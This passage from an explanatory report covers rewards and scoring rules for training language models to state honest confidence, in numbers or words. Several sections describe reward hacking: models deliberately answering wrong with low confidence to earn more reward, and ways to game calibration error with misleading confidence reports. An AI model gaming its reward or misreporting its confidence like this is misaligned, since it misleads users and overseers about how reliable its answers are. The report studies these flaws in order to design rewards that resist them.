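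For categories, the corresponding condition is that, with the lowest word, the score for a right answer must be at least as high as the score for a wrong one. Only the lowest word needs checking, because the slope of the expected score against p increases as the words get stronger. If the lowest word's expected score does not fall as p rises, no other word's does. If the lowest word's score is strictly higher for a right answer, an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected score.

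The three-level table passes, since "low" scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The seven-word score built from the directive's cut points only just passes, because "almost no chance" scores 0 either way, so a model has no reason to prefer an answer with a 4% chance of being right to one that is certainly wrong. Adding a small bonus for every right answer fixes this.

Adding 3 points to every payment for an event that doesn't happen was harmless when the reporter was forecasting. Here it would be a serious mistake:

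| Score | Honest report at p = 0.6 | Deliberate error with the lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | −0.24 | 0 |
| Minus the Brier score, plus 1 if right | 0.36 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, plus 1 if right | −0.07 | 0 |
| Seven words | 1.15 | 0 |
| Seven words, plus 3 if wrong | 2.35 | 3 |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves the corresponding condition for numerical confidence and shows that the problem can arise in practice. Damani and colleagues had earlier tried some vulnerable rewards without finding clear evidence that models exploited them. In the later paper's experiments, models earned a better reward by getting some questions wrong with low confidence. Rewards that met the condition resisted this.

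The same study connects these rewards to the penalties for wrong answers. Every reward that meets the condition is a weighted combination of answer-or-abstain tests with different thresholds t, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong ones. Damani's reward gives each threshold the weight 2(1 − t). The seven-word score combines only six tests, one for each cut point.

### Training on the combined reward

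Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and learns to produce the ones that score higher. Developers usually reward only right answers. In this study, the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The training set had 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

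They measured the result by *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. "New tasks" are six other sets of questions, on subjects from trivia to science:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
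| Right answers only, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Combined reward, tested without the written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |

Compared with ordinary training, the combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the original task but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On new tasks, it more than halved the error. The untrained model's error on those tasks was 0.40, which ordinary training increased and the combined reward reduced.

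Most of this improvement came from reducing the model's overall overconfidence, and less came from teaching it which of its answers were wrong. A model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, only slightly better, while the model rewarded only for right answers scored 0.37.

In mathematics, the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. But a separate judging model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Damani and colleagues closed this gap by first training the model on 500 examples of careful analysis, but accuracy on new tasks then fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

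The written analysis is the main source of extra computation when the model runs, raising the average response from 92 tokens (short pieces of text) to 249. Leaving it out at the end cut this to 113 tokens and kept most of the benefit. Asking the ordinarily trained model for an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the instructions.

A developer could convert the trained model's numbers into the directive's words with a lookup table. On the original task, the average error of 3 points would seldom move an answer far beyond the correct word's range. On new tasks, the average error was 21 points, nearly the full width of the range for "likely". The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

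Work in 2026 has mostly refined this approach. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* describes rewards that favor overconfidence or underconfidence but can still make honesty the best policy. For instance, if every threshold t has the same weight, a right answer with stated confidence c scores c, and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). At 90% confidence, a wrong answer then scores −1.40, compared with −0.81 under Damani's reward, and models trained this way tend to be less confident. The choice of reward matters because training is imperfect, and a model that can't reach the best policy will err in the direction that is penalized less.

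The same study also covers models that must choose from a fixed list of confidence values. Under mild assumptions, the best report is the listed value just above or just below the true probability. This doesn't guarantee the right word, because listing the midpoints of the directive's ranges would bring back the midpoint mistake.

*RL-ARC* (2026) rewards the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as the figure attached to its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that training confidence through written text has its own drawbacks, and proposes getting it from a separate output that developers can train directly. Both methods still express confidence as numbers rather than categories.

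### Training models to hedge in words

Most research on training models to state confidence stems from the 2022 work on GPT-3 by Lin, Hilton and Evans. According to Damani and colleagues, that work used the model's actual accuracy as the target. GPT-3 therefore learned by imitating examples with suitable confidence levels, not from a reward that depended on each outcome.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, also train models by imitation, but use phrases with fixed confidence ranges. The nine phrases run from "impossible" (up to 10%) to "certain" (above 90%), with "likely" at 55–70% and "very likely" at 80–90%. The ranges come from studies of how people interpret such phrases.

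To produce the training examples, they asked a model each question ten times. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other answers that did not contradict it and added the matching confidence phrase. A second model worked the phrase naturally into the sentence. They then trained the original model on the hedged answers.

They scored the result by comparing how confident an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5:

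| OLMo2 13B, an open model | Training questions' source | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, with the phrase inside the sentence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained, with the phrase added at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The gains carried over almost fully to two other question sets, though all three sets consist of short factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Generating the examples took 15 hours and training took about 2.5 hours on one high-end chip, which is little computing time by the standards of the field.

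This method matches a model's words to its consistency, not its chance of being right, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time will learn to call it "certain". The consistency estimates are also rough. If 80% of a model's answers agree with a given answer, all nine comparisons will agree about 13% of the time, and the training example will then contain "certain" instead of "quite likely".

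The two approaches could be combined. A developer could first teach the model the phrases by imitation, then reward it using a table of scores that depend on whether its answers are right. Searches found no training studies from 2026 that use words this way, so it is unknown whether the gains from numerical rewards would carry over.

### Scoring free text

Most chatbot answers contain many claims, some of them hedged. A grader could ask another language model to judge the whole text, but the chatbot may score higher by adding claims that sound good. Research on grading students' reviews of each other's homework has produced a method with stronger guarantees.

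*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier system called ElicitationGPT. A language model condenses the teacher's reviews into a list of points, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. It then checks whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. These three categories form a scale, where silence means the student knows only how often such a point is true.

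Suppose 20% of homework has a particular fault. ElicitationGPT can then use these payments:

| Student's review | Teacher finds the fault | Teacher finds no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says there is no fault | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework scores 0.5 on average whichever option they choose, so inventing a comment doesn't help. A student who has read it and knows the answer scores higher by reporting that answer. This guarantee depends on the language model reading the reviews correctly, but small errors should weaken the incentives only slightly.

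These scores can differ a great deal from the marks a teacher would give. Lu and colleagues therefore search among the proper scores, which reward honesty, for the one closest to the teacher's marks. On homework reviews, their scores matched the marks better than ElicitationGPT's did.

But the method ignores hedges. Lu and colleagues note that "the base case is likely correct" could mean a 70% probability, but they kept only three categories because the reviews in their data almost always took a definite position or none. A chatbot scored this way would get no extra credit for choosing correctly between "likely" and "certain". A grader could have the language model sort each claim into the directive's seven words and then apply the seven-word score. The model would then have to recognize which word a hedge is closest to and check each claim against a reliable answer.

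### Why calibration error is a bad target

Training a model to minimize calibration error would reward dishonesty, because calibration error is not a proper score. A developer might be tempted to do this because researchers report calibration error so often.

Suppose a model gives one answer with a true confidence of 60%. With a single answer in its bin, the calibration error is the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. Honesty gives an average error of 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40. With two independent answers, each with a 60% chance, the best lie is different:

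| Number right | Probability | Error if the model states 60% | Error if the model states 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 36% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| One | 48% | 0.1 | 0 |
| None | 16% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.288 | 0.26 |

Larger samples weaken these incentives but don't remove them. Suppose a model is 90% sure of 50 answers and 50% sure of another 50. If it reports this honestly, chance alone produces an average calibration error of about 0.045. If it states 70% for all 100, more of the random errors cancel and the average calibration error falls to about 0.033. The dishonest report looks better calibrated but hides which answers are reliable. The Brier score correctly gets worse, rising from 0.17 to 0.21.

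Categories make it even easier to cheat on a calibration check. A model that can distinguish 70 right answers from 30 wrong ones could label all 100 "likely" and still pass.

A model that also chooses its answers can get a calibration error of zero by always answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues point this out about Humanity's Last Exam, a test that reports calibration error alongside accuracy.

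Teddy Seidenfeld described the conflict between calibration and honest forecasting in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues designed a measure under which an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable. Developers who don't need a single calibration figure as their target can more simply train on a proper score with a bonus for right answers, as Damani and colleagues did, and use calibration error only to describe the result.
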